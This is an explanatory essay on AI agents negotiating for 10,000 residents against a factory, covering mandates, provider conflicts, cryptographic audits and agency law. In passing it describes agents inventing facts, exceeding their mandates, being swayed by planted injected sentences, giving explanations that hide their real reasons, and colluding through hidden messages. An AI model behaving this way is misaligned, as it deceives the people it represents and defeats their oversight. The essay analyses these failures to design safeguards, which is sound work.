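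Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew their users. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of the possible pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. Anthropic also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent had bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A better model would not correct a mandate that put the residents' goals in the wrong order, so money spent on interviews might do them more good than money spent on the negotiator.

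The agents also sometimes made things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one said it had been busy moving into a new home. This was a joke among colleagues, but if an agent representing residents invented an asthma attack, the factory could use the lie to discredit the genuine cases.

Bargaining well and keeping to a mandate are also separate abilities. In Liu's test, faithful success tended to rise with model size within a family, but the trend was not statistically significant. Across families, size predicted faithful success poorly. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, reached 54%, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b reached 38%. Residents could have each candidate negotiate mock versions of their dispute under their mandate, then compare the candidates on both the prices they get and the breaches they commit.

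### One provider on both sides

Every agent in Project Deal ran on a model from one company, and the same could happen in real negotiations. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* offers businesses a blueprint for setting up agents in days. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes a personal agent that Anthropic has released as a research preview to some paying subscribers, through a waiting list. A shop and its customer could therefore both rely on Claude. Neither product is designed for bargaining over pollution, and neither is evidence that Anthropic favours either side.

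A provider that ran both agents would still have a conflict of interest, like a lawyer who acted for both the residents and the factory. It could hold both sides' limits on its own servers, and the factory's owner might be a large customer for its many other services, while the town would buy only one negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents. A provider that took a fee on each completed deal would profit from an agent that gave in easily.

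A shared model creates a further risk even if the provider is honest. The factory could run the same model privately, give it a plausible version of the residents' mandate, and rehearse the negotiation a thousand times to learn which arguments bring the price down. Anthropic's dozens of repeated trading floors show that such rehearsals are practical. The residents could rehearse too, but they would know less about the company's finances, so their simulation of the factory's side would be less accurate. Keeping the choice of model secret, or changing the model shortly before the talks, would make the factory's rehearsals less useful.

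Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for "agent advocates", which are agents that the user controls. They worry that the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce will otherwise control people's agents too, and use them to extend surveillance and make it harder to leave their platforms. Building agent advocates would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rivals.

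The residents' agent could be an open-weight model running on computers that an independent body controls. The factory's supplier could then neither see the residents' limit nor switch the agent off. But the agent may be a weaker negotiator. All 17 models in Liu's test were open-weight, and the best failed in a quarter of the scenarios. A commercial model might bargain better, and the residents would then have to decide how much money their independence was worth. As a compromise, they could buy a commercial model from a provider that does not supply the factory, under a contract that forbids the provider to share or reuse their data.

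### Who pays for the residents' agent

Unlike a single consumer, a group of 10,000 residents can share the cost of a better agent. If each contributed $10, they would raise $100,000. But every resident would benefit whether or not she contributed, so many would leave their neighbours to pay.

Krier proposes public funding. It would remove the need to collect money door to door and let a poor town hire as good an agent as a rich one, although the poor town might still accept a lower price because it needs the cash. A national fund with no stake in the project would be a safer source than a town council that hoped for more tax revenue from a bigger factory. Such a council would be a poor choice to select the residents' negotiator, and it could cut the budget if the talks dragged on.

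The factory could also be required to pay, as long as it had no say in how the money was spent. The payment would have to be due before the talks and not depend on their outcome. If the agent's supplier received a share of the settlement, it would earn nothing when the agent walked away, as the mandate requires for an offer of $3.9 million.

Even with equal budgets, the company would have an advantage, because it knows its own costs and can draw on engineers and lawyers who have worked on the plant for years. Some public money would probably be better spent on an air-quality expert than on a more powerful model. Funders could also withhold payment until a supplier's agent has shown in trial negotiations that it asks for approval before signing an agreement.

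## How can a mandate and a negotiation be audited?

Trial negotiations show how an agent behaves in rehearsal. After the real talks, the residents near the factory need to know whether a $5 million payment was a proper result. An auditor has to determine this from the audit trail, because it cannot be judged from the size of the payment.

Ordinary software would give the auditor little reliable evidence. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes current agents' decision logs as typically informal text, with no guarantee that anyone can verify them.

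### What an auditor has to reconstruct

| Question | Records the auditor needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the organisers ask? | The roll, the notices and the list of interviews | Nobody contacted the tenants in one block |
| What did the residents say? | Interview transcripts and corrections | The agent recorded "would rather not" as "never" |
| How did their answers become the mandate? | The rule for combining answers, and the instructions for any model that summarised them | Someone dropped the 1,000 refusals before calculating the limit |
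| Who approved the mandate, and what did they know? | The votes, and the text and health evidence that voters saw | Voters saw a summary that left out the night-time cap |
| What did each side offer? | Every message, offer and panel decision | The agent told the panel that a $4.5 million offer was $5.5 million |
| Where did the money go? | The company's payment and the residents' receipts | Someone collected the shares of residents who had died |

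An audit of the mandate examines the residents' answers, the rule that combined them and the approval. An audit of conduct examines the offers, the panel's decisions and the payments. The two audits can give opposite results. If the survey left out every tenant, an agent that respected the $4 million limit would pass the audit of conduct, although its mandate was unsound. An agent with a sound mandate would fail the audit of conduct if it took $5 million without asking the panel. Auditors should report the two findings separately. They can also check the mandate before talks begin, when the organisers can still interview any tenants the survey missed.

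Some of the audit is arithmetic. If the rule sets the limit at the lowest payment that at least half the residents find acceptable, anyone with the 10,000 answers can recalculate it. A summary by a language model is harder to check, because the same model may write something different on a second run and its provider may have withdrawn it by then. The organisers should save the model's version, its instructions and the order in which it received the statements. The auditor also needs to phone some residents, because the records can be consistent and still be wrong about what residents said.

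*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) shows how to connect an agreement to the money behind it. In its example, an airline's agent buys hotel rooms. The design separates the agent's general authority from its mandate for the purchase, and keeps a receipt for its authority to accept. Before publishing an acceptance, the airline's system reserves the most the airline could owe under that exact version of the offer. A database rule prevents a repeated message from reserving the money twice. The factory could similarly set aside $5 million before the residents' agent signed. The auditor could then match one offer to one panel approval and one sum of money.

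### Who can see the limit

The residents should be able to read what the agent may do in their name, and so should a neighbour whom the organisers left off the roll. But the factory can also read anything that is published, and in Liu's test the rule-based agent lost its whole gain once it disclosed its limit.

Councils in California face the same conflict when they buy or sell land. Under *Government Code section 54956.8*, a council must first name, in open session, its negotiators, the property and the people they may negotiate with. It may then meet in private to give the negotiators authority over the price and payment terms. The First Amendment Coalition's *Asked and Answered* (2009) cites a 1999 appeal court ruling, which reasoned that the other party should not be able to sit in while the council works out its terms. Once the agreement is final, California requires the council to report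 its approval and the substance of the agreement.

People can still disagree about how much the private session may cover. San Diego's council held closed sessions on property deals for a large redevelopment around a ballpark. A trial court issued an order about what the council had to disclose and what it could discuss in private. The council appealed, and in *Shapiro v. San Diego City Council* (2002) the California Court of Appeal upheld the order.

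The residents' mandate could follow the same pattern. The organisers would publish the goals, the night-time cap, the equal division of the money and the expiry date. They would keep both price thresholds and the $500,000 value of the filters secret, because the factory could exploit all three. The residents could still vote on the rule that produces the limit without seeing the number. However, the factory could estimate the limit by surveying a few hundred residents and applying the published rule.

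### A sealed commitment

If the limit is secret, somebody could change it after the negotiation. Suppose the agent accepts $3.5 million, and its operator then produces a mandate with a limit of $3 million. A cryptographic commitment would expose the substitution. As *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) explains, a bidder can send a commitment that hides the bid, then later use it to prove what the bid was. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) includes this step in an auction protocol for AI agents. The following application to the residents' mandate is only an illustration.

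The method needs a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With the hash functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same hash.

1. The organisers write the secret part of the mandate, m, and their software generates a random string, r.
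2. Before the talks, the agent publishes c = H(m ‖ r), the hash of the two joined together.
3. After the talks, it reveals m and r. Anyone who has them can calculate the hash and compare it with c.

The random string stops the factory from guessing the limit. If the organisers had hashed the mandate alone, and the factory knew all of its wording except the price, an ordinary computer could try every whole-dollar figure up to $10 million and find the match in seconds. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the factory would have to try them all with each price. At a trillion guesses a second, ruling out a single price would take about 10¹⁹ years.

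The scheme fails if nobody opens the commitment. The 2020 auction paper discusses a similar problem, in which an auctioneer submits fake bids and then declines to reveal them. An operator whose agent had broken the mandate could claim to have lost the random string. It could also publish two commitments, one to $3 million and one to $4 million, and open whichever suited it. The residents would need to allow only one commitment, deposit it with an outside body, and treat a refusal to open it as a failed audit.

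Opening the commitment in public would also harm the residents the next time they negotiated. Their agreement expires after five years. If the factory had paid $7 million and then learned the residents would have accepted $4 million, it would probably start the next talks at about $4 million. Any other company that wanted to build in the town would also know the $4 million figure.

The agent could show the limit to the auditor alone, but auditors can leak it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells how Goethe sold the right to publish a poem. He left his minimum price with his lawyer to find out what the publisher would really pay. The lawyer told the publisher the price, and the publisher could then offer exactly that amount.

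### Checking a price that stays secret

Canetti and colleagues offer a method that needs no lawyer. A seller commits to a hidden price and later uses a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Krier mentions, to show that a bid was too low without revealing the price. The method suits the residents because they are selling their consent.

In the simplest version, the seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately. Suppose the residents' limit is a whole number of millions from 0 to 7, which takes three binary digits. Their limit of $4 million is written as 100. If the factory offers $3 million, the agent has to prove that the limit is at least $4 million. The numbers from 4 to 7 all start with 1 and those from 0 to 3 all start with 0, so the agent only has to prove that the limit's first digit is 1. The factory learns that $3 million was too low, but not whether the limit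 is $4 million or $7 million.

To commit to a digit, the seller takes one public number if the digit is 0 and another if it is 1, then raises that number to a secret random power in a special arithmetic. If the numbers are large enough, no ordinary computer can work out the power from the result, although a powerful quantum computer could. The seller can prove that she knows the power without revealing it. Canetti and colleagues say a smartwatch could do the calculations.

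The same proof works in the other direction. After a $5 million deal, the agent could show every resident that its limit had been no higher than $5 million, and the factory would learn almost nothing. But the agent should wait until the talks are over. If it attached a proof to each refusal of an offer below its limit, the factory could raise its offer in small steps and find the limit when the proofs stopped.

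These proofs work only for exact statements, such as "the payment was at least the limit", and not for ones like "the agent tried to keep smoke away from the school". They also cannot show that $4 million was the right limit, since an organiser could commit to a figure of his own and prove that the agent had respected it.

### Signed mandates and chained logs

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a separate program that would sit between an agent and its tools, check every action against a signed mandate, and block anything the mandate did not allow. Racioppi was still building the system and reports no results.

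The principal signs the mandate with a secret digital key. The signature shows that whoever held the key approved this exact text, because it no longer matches the text if anyone changes a word. It does not show that the signer understood the text or had the right to speak for 10,000 people.

Each kind of action is either automatic, needs a person's confirmation, or is forbidden. The residents' mandate already divides offers in this way. The check does not use a language model. The person who confirms an action sees the action itself beside the relevant clause of the mandate.

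The program records every decision in a chained log. Leaving out some details, the hash of record i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

which means that each hash depends on the one before it. Suppose record 7 is a factory offer of $5.5 million, and record 8 is the agent's refusal without consulting the panel. If the operator later changes the offer to $3.5 million to excuse the refusal, the hash of record 7 changes, and so does every hash after it.

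An operator who held the only copy of the log could rewrite it and recalculate the whole chain in moments. Racioppi therefore proposes that an outside service timestamp a summary of the log at regular intervals, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the summary. The operator could still suppress a record before the next timestamp, so Racioppi suggests shorter intervals or a second party's signature. In the factory case, the two agents could sign for each message they received, so that neither side could delete one unnoticed.

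The log should be complete for anything the agent does through its tools, because the tools accept instructions only from the checking program. It would not include a phone call between the factory's manager and a member of the panel.

An auditor also can't rely on the agent's own explanation to learn its real reasons. A model can write a sensible explanation for accepting $5 million even if it accepted because of a sentence planted in the factory's message. The auditor could test for this by restoring the conversation, removing the sentence and running the decision a hundred times. If the agent usually held out for more, the sentence probably mattered. This test works only if the same version of the model is still available, and evidence of how the model tends to decide is weaker than knowing what happened in the original run.

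### Proof of authority and the EU wallet

The factory needs evidence too, because it could pay $5 million to an agent with no power to bind anyone. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes how the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that holds verified credentials, could supply this evidence. For example, the wallet could hold an electronic attestation that an agent may spend up to €100 on behalf of a named person, and a shop could check this online. If the agent exceeded its authority, the person would generally not be bound unless the other side had good reason to think the agent was allowed to act, which is called apparent authority.

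An attestation like this would reveal to the shop the most the customer could pay, and a similar one for the factory would reveal the residents' limit. The wallet has a feature that might help, which Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) calls selective disclosure. A user can prove that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth. A credential designed in the same way could confirm that the agent's authority covered a $5 million agreement without showing the limit of that authority.

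None of this was ready in late 2026. Every member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private businesses must accept wallets a year later. Weeks before the first deadline, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that the European Commission had not listed any national wallet as certified. Germany planned to launch in January 2027 without qualified electronic signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*.

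Individuals and legal entities such as companies can hold the wallet, but 10,000 neighbours would have to form a legal entity to hold one as a group. The EU is also considering a separate wallet for businesses and public bodies. The European Parliament's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* says this wallet would include digital management of mandates and rights of representation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* reports that member states do not intend it to change existing powers of attorney or legal mandates. A residents' association might one day hold a digital mandate, but other law would still determine whether it could speak for the tenants.

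### How many records to check

An auditor who can't check all 10,000 interviews can check a random sample. If a fraction b of the records contain a breach, each record is clean with probability 1 − b, and n random records are all clean with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

If 2% of records contain a breach, an auditor who samples 150 records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% of records contain a breach, the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

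The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the records she checks. If she overlooks one in five, the 95% falls to about 91%. It also assumes that nobody influences which records are chosen, so she should draw the sample herself after the operator has sealed the log.

A random sample of the whole town can miss errors in a small group. Suppose the agent wrongly recorded the answers of 60 of the 600 residents with breathing problems. An auditor who sampled 150 records from the whole roll would have only a 59% chance of finding at least one of these errors, but if she sampled just 30 records from the group of 600, her chance would be about 96%.

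Sampling is a poor way to audit the messages in a single negotiation, because an agent that reveals the limit even once does the full damage. If one message in 2,000 reveals it, a sample of 150 would catch that message less than 8% of the time. Every message therefore has to be read. A language model could do a first reading cheaply, but the factory's messages might contain instructions aimed at the auditor's model too, so people should read every message the model flags and some of those it passes.

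The formula is more useful for a provider whose agent conducts hundreds of negotiations. In Liu's test, even the models that overstepped least took an unauthorised step in about 2% of episodes. At that rate, an audit of 150 episodes would probably find at least one such step.

### Who audits, and who pays

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, as in many regulated markets, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the market so that auditors had a reason to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful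 and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then polluted less.

The factory could pay for the audit, as it could for the residents' agent, but it should not choose the auditor, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the findings. The supplier of the residents' agent also has an interest in a clean report. The body that drew up the roll cannot audit the mandate, because it would be checking its own work. Residents have a conflict of interest once they are paid, since few would welcome a finding that put their $500 at risk.

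The Gujarat result may apply better to auditing an agent's conduct than to auditing its mandate. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but it can't measure what a resident wanted six months ago, before she knew the price.

An audit also exposes residents' private information. The records show who is ill and who would have settled for $100, and the factory could use them to approach individually those who would accept the least. Racioppi would keep sensitive details out of the log and store only their hashes, so that an auditor could ask to see a particular detail later. A random string should be added to each detail before hashing, because otherwise anybody could guess an entry such as "asthma: yes" and check it against the hash. The auditor could work with files identified by number instead of name, and the keeper of the roll could put her in touch with the residents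 in her sample.

A study for Germany's consumer federation, described by Biometric Update, found that organisations that receive signed credentials from a wallet could pool them to link one person's activity across different services. If a clinic and a factory did this, they could identify a resident whose file had only a number on it.

### Agents that check each other

Agents might eventually do some of this checking themselves. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has set out a programme with nearly £50 million in funding to build tools for agents that deal with each other without an intermediary. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (second version, February 2026), uses Krier's example of a delivery vehicle that pays to enter a street.

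The thesis divides an agent's work into four parts: finding out what its user requires, negotiating with other agents, choosing or designing a secure procedure, and reporting back. The reporting tool would turn the full record of the agent's actions into a short statement that the user could verify, which is close to an automatic audit of conduct. ARIA treats as an open question whether an agent can prove the chain of its interactions, and it expects to concentrate on negotiation and security instead. It also leaves mainly to the AI industry the problem of alignment, meaning whether agents faithfully represent their users' preferences. Its tools could therefore help show that an agent had respected the $4 million limit, but someone else would have to check that the residents wanted that limit.

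ARIA plans to test agents in an open competition called the Arena. Each agent will receive a task and a set of security rules, and will earn separate scores for completing the task and for keeping the rules. Some teams will enter only to make other agents break their rules. A factory's agent might apply similar pressure, and the competition would give residents a public record of which agents had withstood it. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, a short project by Marro and colleagues that ARIA funded before the Arena, examined whether agents that don't trust each other can negotiate binding rules and then follow them.

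ARIA also warns that agents with cryptographic skills could collude against people, and says agents may be able to send hidden messages. The representative agent could disclose the limit in a routine-looking sentence about wind speeds. Even with valid signatures and a complete log, an auditor who read every word could miss it. Restricting the agents to forms with fixed fields for price and emissions would leave much less room to hide a message, but it would also prevent offers that the form's designers had not foreseen, such as moving the chimney.

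## Can people approve a mandate or an agreement after the fact?

An audit could find that the agent accepted the factory's $5 million without asking the panel, and the residents might still want the money. Approving the deal at that stage differs from voting on a provisional agreement and from reviewing the mandate later.

| | Voting on a provisional agreement | Adopting an unauthorised act | Reviewing an earlier approval |
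|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before | The agent agreed to $5 million, subject to a vote | The agent signed for $5 million without asking the panel | The residents approved a mandate based on a survey that left out the tenants |
| Who decides | The residents | The residents | An independent reviewer |
| What happens if the answer is no | The talks resume or end | The deal fails, unless the factory had good reason to think the agent could sign | The reviewer changes or revokes a deal that people may already have acted on |

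People call both kinds of approval by the residents "ratification". Agency law has detailed rules for ratifying an unauthorised act, and most of them also make sense for a vote.

### What the law asks of a late approval

Section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, treats an act that the principal ratifies as if the agent had been authorised all along. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes the rules as a compromise between making sure the principal really consents and protecting the other party from unfair harm while it waits for the principal's decision.

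Consent requires knowledge of the material facts. DeMott discusses a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client got $25,000 from a fund that compensates the victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that this was not clearly ratification, because nothing the client signed for the fund indicated that taking its money would approve the lawyer's deal. Residents who cashed a $500 cheque marked "community payment" could similarly argue that they had not approved the factory deal. To approve it, they would need to know its terms and the health evidence, and that the agent had skipped the panel.

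The principal must also approve the whole transaction or none of it. The residents could not keep the $5 million and strike out a clause that allows more smoke at night, because the factory never agreed to that bargain. Dutch law sometimes makes the other party accept a partial approval, but most of the legal systems that DeMott compares do not. Residents who ratified the agreement would also take on responsibility for how the agent got it. If the agent had invented an asthma attack to raise the price, they could be liable for the lie.

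Approval after the fact may be unfair to the factory, because the residents can wait to see how prices move before they decide. If the price of the factory's product doubled in the meantime, they could reject the $5 million and demand more, and if it fell, they could hold the factory to the $5 million. American law lets the other party withdraw before ratification, but English law does not. German law lets the other party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal. Two weeks is very little time to consult 10,000 people, so the factory should promise in the provisional agreement to keep its offer open until the vote.

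Under the Restatement, a principal can ratify an agent's act only if the principal existed when the agent acted. If a town's residents founded an association a month after the agent signed, the association could not ratify that signature. It could make a new contract on the same terms, but the factory would be free to refuse. The organisers can avoid this by setting up the association before the talks begin.

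Ratification usually releases the agent from the principal's claims, but not when the principal approves only to avoid a loss. In an example from the Restatement, an agent lends his principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal can claim in the bankruptcy without giving up her claim against the agent. Suppose the agent had signed for $3.9 million and the factory had already expanded. If the residents approved the deal because they would otherwise get nothing, they should likewise still be able to pursue the agent's supplier for the missing $100,000.

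### When the agent is software

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. "Person" here includes organisations. In a textbook, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

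On a strict reading, the residents would then have nothing to ratify. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a strict view of a related point in a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the message, but the court held that they could not have, because the sender was neither their agent nor claiming to be.

The simplest answer is to look for the person or organisation that runs the software. If a supplier runs it under a contract with the residents' association, the supplier is the legal agent and the software is its tool, so the association can ratify what the supplier did. If the association runs the software itself, the agent's message is more like a letter the association sent by mistake, and the question is whether the factory was entitled to rely on it.

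European law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Rida describes an AI agent under that law as a technical means of expressing somebody's will, without legal personality. If the software exceeds clear instructions, the user may have a claim against its provider, either under the contract or under product liability rules that now expressly cover AI systems. The residents' contract with their supplier should specify who pays if the agent exceeds its instructions, because a court can't order a program to pay damages.

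### A landlord that disowned its assistant

A dispute in Raleigh, North Carolina, shows what can happen when nobody has settled these questions. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a report by the local television station WRAL. Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments, owed almost $4,000 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email asking when she could pay. She suggested 30 November and got a reply saying that the date worked. Days later she received an eviction notice.

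Both emails came from the landlord's AI assistant, Olivia. According to WRAL, the complex had told residents in December 2025 that the assistant could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages were supposed to be labeled as AI, but the ones Mack received were not. They were signed in the complex's name and mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling. Mack alleges that a leasing agent told her Olivia had granted the extension by mistake.

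Sukheja, in *Woman evicted from North Carolina home after apartment's AI assistant approves rent*, reports that the landlord's spokesman said a court had ruled for the complex on 23 October, two weeks before the emails. He said that the emails concerned only the debt and did not change the court's order, and that the office told Mack on 18 November that a payment plan would not stop the eviction. Mack replied that after earlier judgments against her, the landlord had let her stay once she paid. UKNIP's *Tenant says AI chatbot approved late rent before eviction* notes that nobody has established what legal effect the messages had.

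The landlord never ratified the extension, but it may be bound by it anyway. Under the Restatement, an agent "or other actor" can have apparent authority if something the principal did led people to reasonably believe the actor had authority. The landlord told tenants that Olivia handled rent questions, which looks like such an act. A court could decide that the landlord had to accept payment of the debt until 30 November. It could also decide that no email about a debt, even from a human manager, suspends a court order. The case therefore does not show that companies can freely disown promises made through their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

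Apparent authority could also work against the residents. If their association introduced the agent to the factory as its negotiator and mentioned no restrictions, the factory might reasonably believe that the agent could sign for $5 million. The deal could then bind the association even if nobody had asked the panel, and a later vote would not change that. The association can prevent this by telling the factory in writing, before the talks, that no agreement takes effect without a vote. This warning reveals neither of the secret price thresholds. If the residents later revoke the mandate, they have to tell the factory that too, because an agent's apparent authority can outlast its real authority.

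### Who could approve for 10,000 people

The Restatement allows several people to appoint one agent as "coprincipals", so in theory each of the 10,000 residents could be a principal. But each would have to authorise the agent, and one resident's later approval would not bind her neighbour. An individual's death also ends the agent's authority to act for her, once the agent learns of it. If 1% of the town died each year, the agent would lose authority in this way about 50 times during a six-month mandate.

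An organisation avoids this, and three kinds could stand in for the residents.

| Body | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' association | Instruct the agent, hold votes and sign the agreement | It speaks only for people who join |
| Trust | Hold the money, including the shares of children and people who move in later | The trustees decide, and the beneficiaries usually cannot instruct them |
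| Municipality | Sign contracts and enforce them for years | It may want the tax revenue, and its borders may not match the smoke |

An association to make the decisions and a trust to handle the money would probably work better together than either would alone. Neither can give up the rights of a resident who refuses to join. Unions and class actions can bind people who disagree, but both get this power from the law.

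Under American labour law, once a majority of the workers in a bargaining unit choose a union, it negotiates for everyone in the unit. Its leaders reach a provisional contract, and the members usually vote on it. The union's own rules, not federal law, require this vote. Workers who have not joined usually cannot vote, though the contract covers them. If the members reject the contract, the negotiators resume bargaining, and the members can strike to support their demands.

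In a class action, a few named plaintiffs and their lawyers settle on behalf of everyone in the same position, without a vote. Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to hold a hearing and find that the settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge considers whether the lawyers represented the class well, whether the sides negotiated at arm's length, what the members receive compared with the cost and risk of a trial, and whether the settlement treats members fairly relative to one another. Members can object, and in most cases about money they can leave the class and keep their own claims. The judge must also approve any payment to an objector for dropping an objection.

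Each process catches problems that the other misses. A union vote shows whether the members want the contract, but a majority can approve terms that hurt a few of them. A judge can protect a minority by asking whether the deal treats people equally. But by the hearing, the lawyers on both sides want approval, so the judge may hear little criticism unless someone objects. For the factory, 9,400 residents could outvote the 600 with breathing problems, while a judge alone could not tell how much the town minded the smoke. The residents need both a vote on the deal and an independent check on how it treats the people it harms most. A statute would also have to make the result binding on those who voted no.

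### How a required vote changes the price

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 paper by the political scientist Robert Putnam, explains why a negotiator may benefit from having to win a vote at home. Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each then needs approval from the people they represent. His term for the set of agreements those people would approve is the "win-set". A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that voters will reject a low offer, but if it is too small, it contains nothing the other side can accept. Putnam observed that the US separation of powers, under which treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, gives American negotiators more bargaining power but leaves less room for cooperation.

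Suppose the factory offers the residents $5 million. It could pay up to $8 million, but the residents do not know this. Half of them would vote yes at $4 million, 55% at $5 million, 60% at $6 million, and 75% only at $12 million.

| Share of votes needed | Lowest payment that would pass | What happens to the $5 million offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 million | It passes |
| 60% | $6 million | It fails, and the factory can afford to add $1 million |
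| 75% | $12 million | It fails, and the factory cannot pay enough |

With a 60% rule, the agent could refuse the $5 million without seeming greedy, and each resident would get at least $100 more because of the vote. With a 75% rule, everyone who would happily have taken $500 would get nothing. The residents have to choose the rule without knowing the factory's maximum, so they can't be sure which result they will get.

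The advantage also depends on whether the factory believes the residents' agent. A corporate agent might assume that the residents will give in when offered real money, and refuse to improve its offer until they have voted no. In September 2024, nearly 95% of the Boeing machinists who voted rejected a 25% pay rise that their union's leaders had recommended. They went on strike and accepted 38% in November, after about seven weeks without their normal pay. Residents near a factory have less to lose by waiting, since the existing law keeps the air as it is, although the delay would hurt people who need the money.

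Putnam distinguished negotiators who deliberately break a promise from those who cannot get it approved, and called the second case involuntary defection. If the factory fears this, it may offer less because it could spend months on a deal that might collapse, or it may offer slightly more to make the vote safe. The factory's agent can also use the need for approval as a bargaining tactic if the company's board has to approve the price.

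Publishing the vote count also shows the other side how many people support the deal. If 90% of the residents approved $5 million, the factory would conclude that it could have paid less and would probably offer less in the next talks. To avoid this, the organisers could announce only whether the deal passed and let the auditor check the count.

### What silence can show

Most of the 10,000 residents may not vote, and the result would then depend more on how their silence is counted than on the votes cast. Suppose 1,100 vote for the deal, 1,900 vote against it and 7,000 do nothing. If silence counts as approval, the deal passes with 81%, although nearly two-thirds of the people who voted opposed it. If silence counts as refusal, no deal can pass at that turnout, even if all 3,000 voters want it.

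American courts accept silence as approval in some circumstances. Under North Carolina's model jury instruction, published by the UNC School of Government, a person can ratify a transaction by silence if she knew the material facts and her silence clearly showed that she intended to accept it. She has no duty to investigate, although a jury may find that she knew what anyone of ordinary intelligence would have worked out. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events.

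DeMott gives two situations in which it is reasonable to infer consent from silence. In the first, the other party has learned from past dealings to treat silence as approval. In the second, the principal keeps a benefit her agent obtained, although she may not know what the agent did to get it, or may be entitled to it anyway. South African law goes furthest in protecting the principal, because her conduct counts as ratification only if it has no other reasonable explanation. A resident who ignores an email about the factory may be ill, busy or unable to read it, or may have mistaken it for an advertisement.

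The public can also be held to an approval it never gave. If the association's chair announced before the votes were counted that the deal had passed, and the factory ordered new equipment as a result, the association might be unable to deny the approval later. Lawyers call this estoppel. One designated official should therefore announce the result, and the factory should know who that is.

Complaints also reveal few of the errors in a mandate. Suppose the residents' agents misrepresented 600 of the 10,000, and 9% of those 600 check and complain, about the same share as revised an opinion on Habermolt. The organisers would receive

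600 × 0.09 = 54

complaints, and might conclude that the mandate was right for more than 99% of the town. The real error rate would be 6%.

Questioning a random sample works much better. If an independent body interviewed 400 residents and compared their answers with the records, it would expect to find about 24 errors. With a share of errors p and a sample of n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

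1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/400) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The body could report that between about 4% and 8% of residents were misrepresented. This assumes that nearly everyone in the sample agrees to an interview. If the misrepresented residents are also the hardest to reach, the estimate will be too low.

The sample measures the problem but identifies only about 24 of the 600 people, so the organisers would still have to contact the rest of the town to fix it. They could start with groups with many errors, such as residents whose agents conducted the interview in a second language.

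### Money and persuasion before the vote

Company law has long dealt with approval by scattered owners. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that stockholders can excuse an agent's disloyal act if they learn everything relevant about it and then give "knowing and uncoerced assent". People voting on the factory's offer could both lack relevant information and be under coercion.

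The payment compensates residents for putting up with the smoke, so it is a legitimate reason to vote yes. A payment for the vote itself is different. Under the 60% rule, the factory would have to add $1 million to its offer, or $100 for every resident. It could instead promise a $100 bonus only to people who voted yes. If 6,000 of them did, the bonus would cost $600,000, and the residents who objected most would get none of it. A secret ballot makes such a promise hard to keep, because the company cannot tell how anyone voted. The audit trail should therefore record who voted but not how.

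Paying out the money before the vote would also distort the result. A family that had already spent its $500 on a car repair could not easily return the money, and would probably vote to keep the deal. The factory might then argue that keeping the money counted as approval. Waiting for payment is harder on poor residents than on rich ones, so the voting period should be short.

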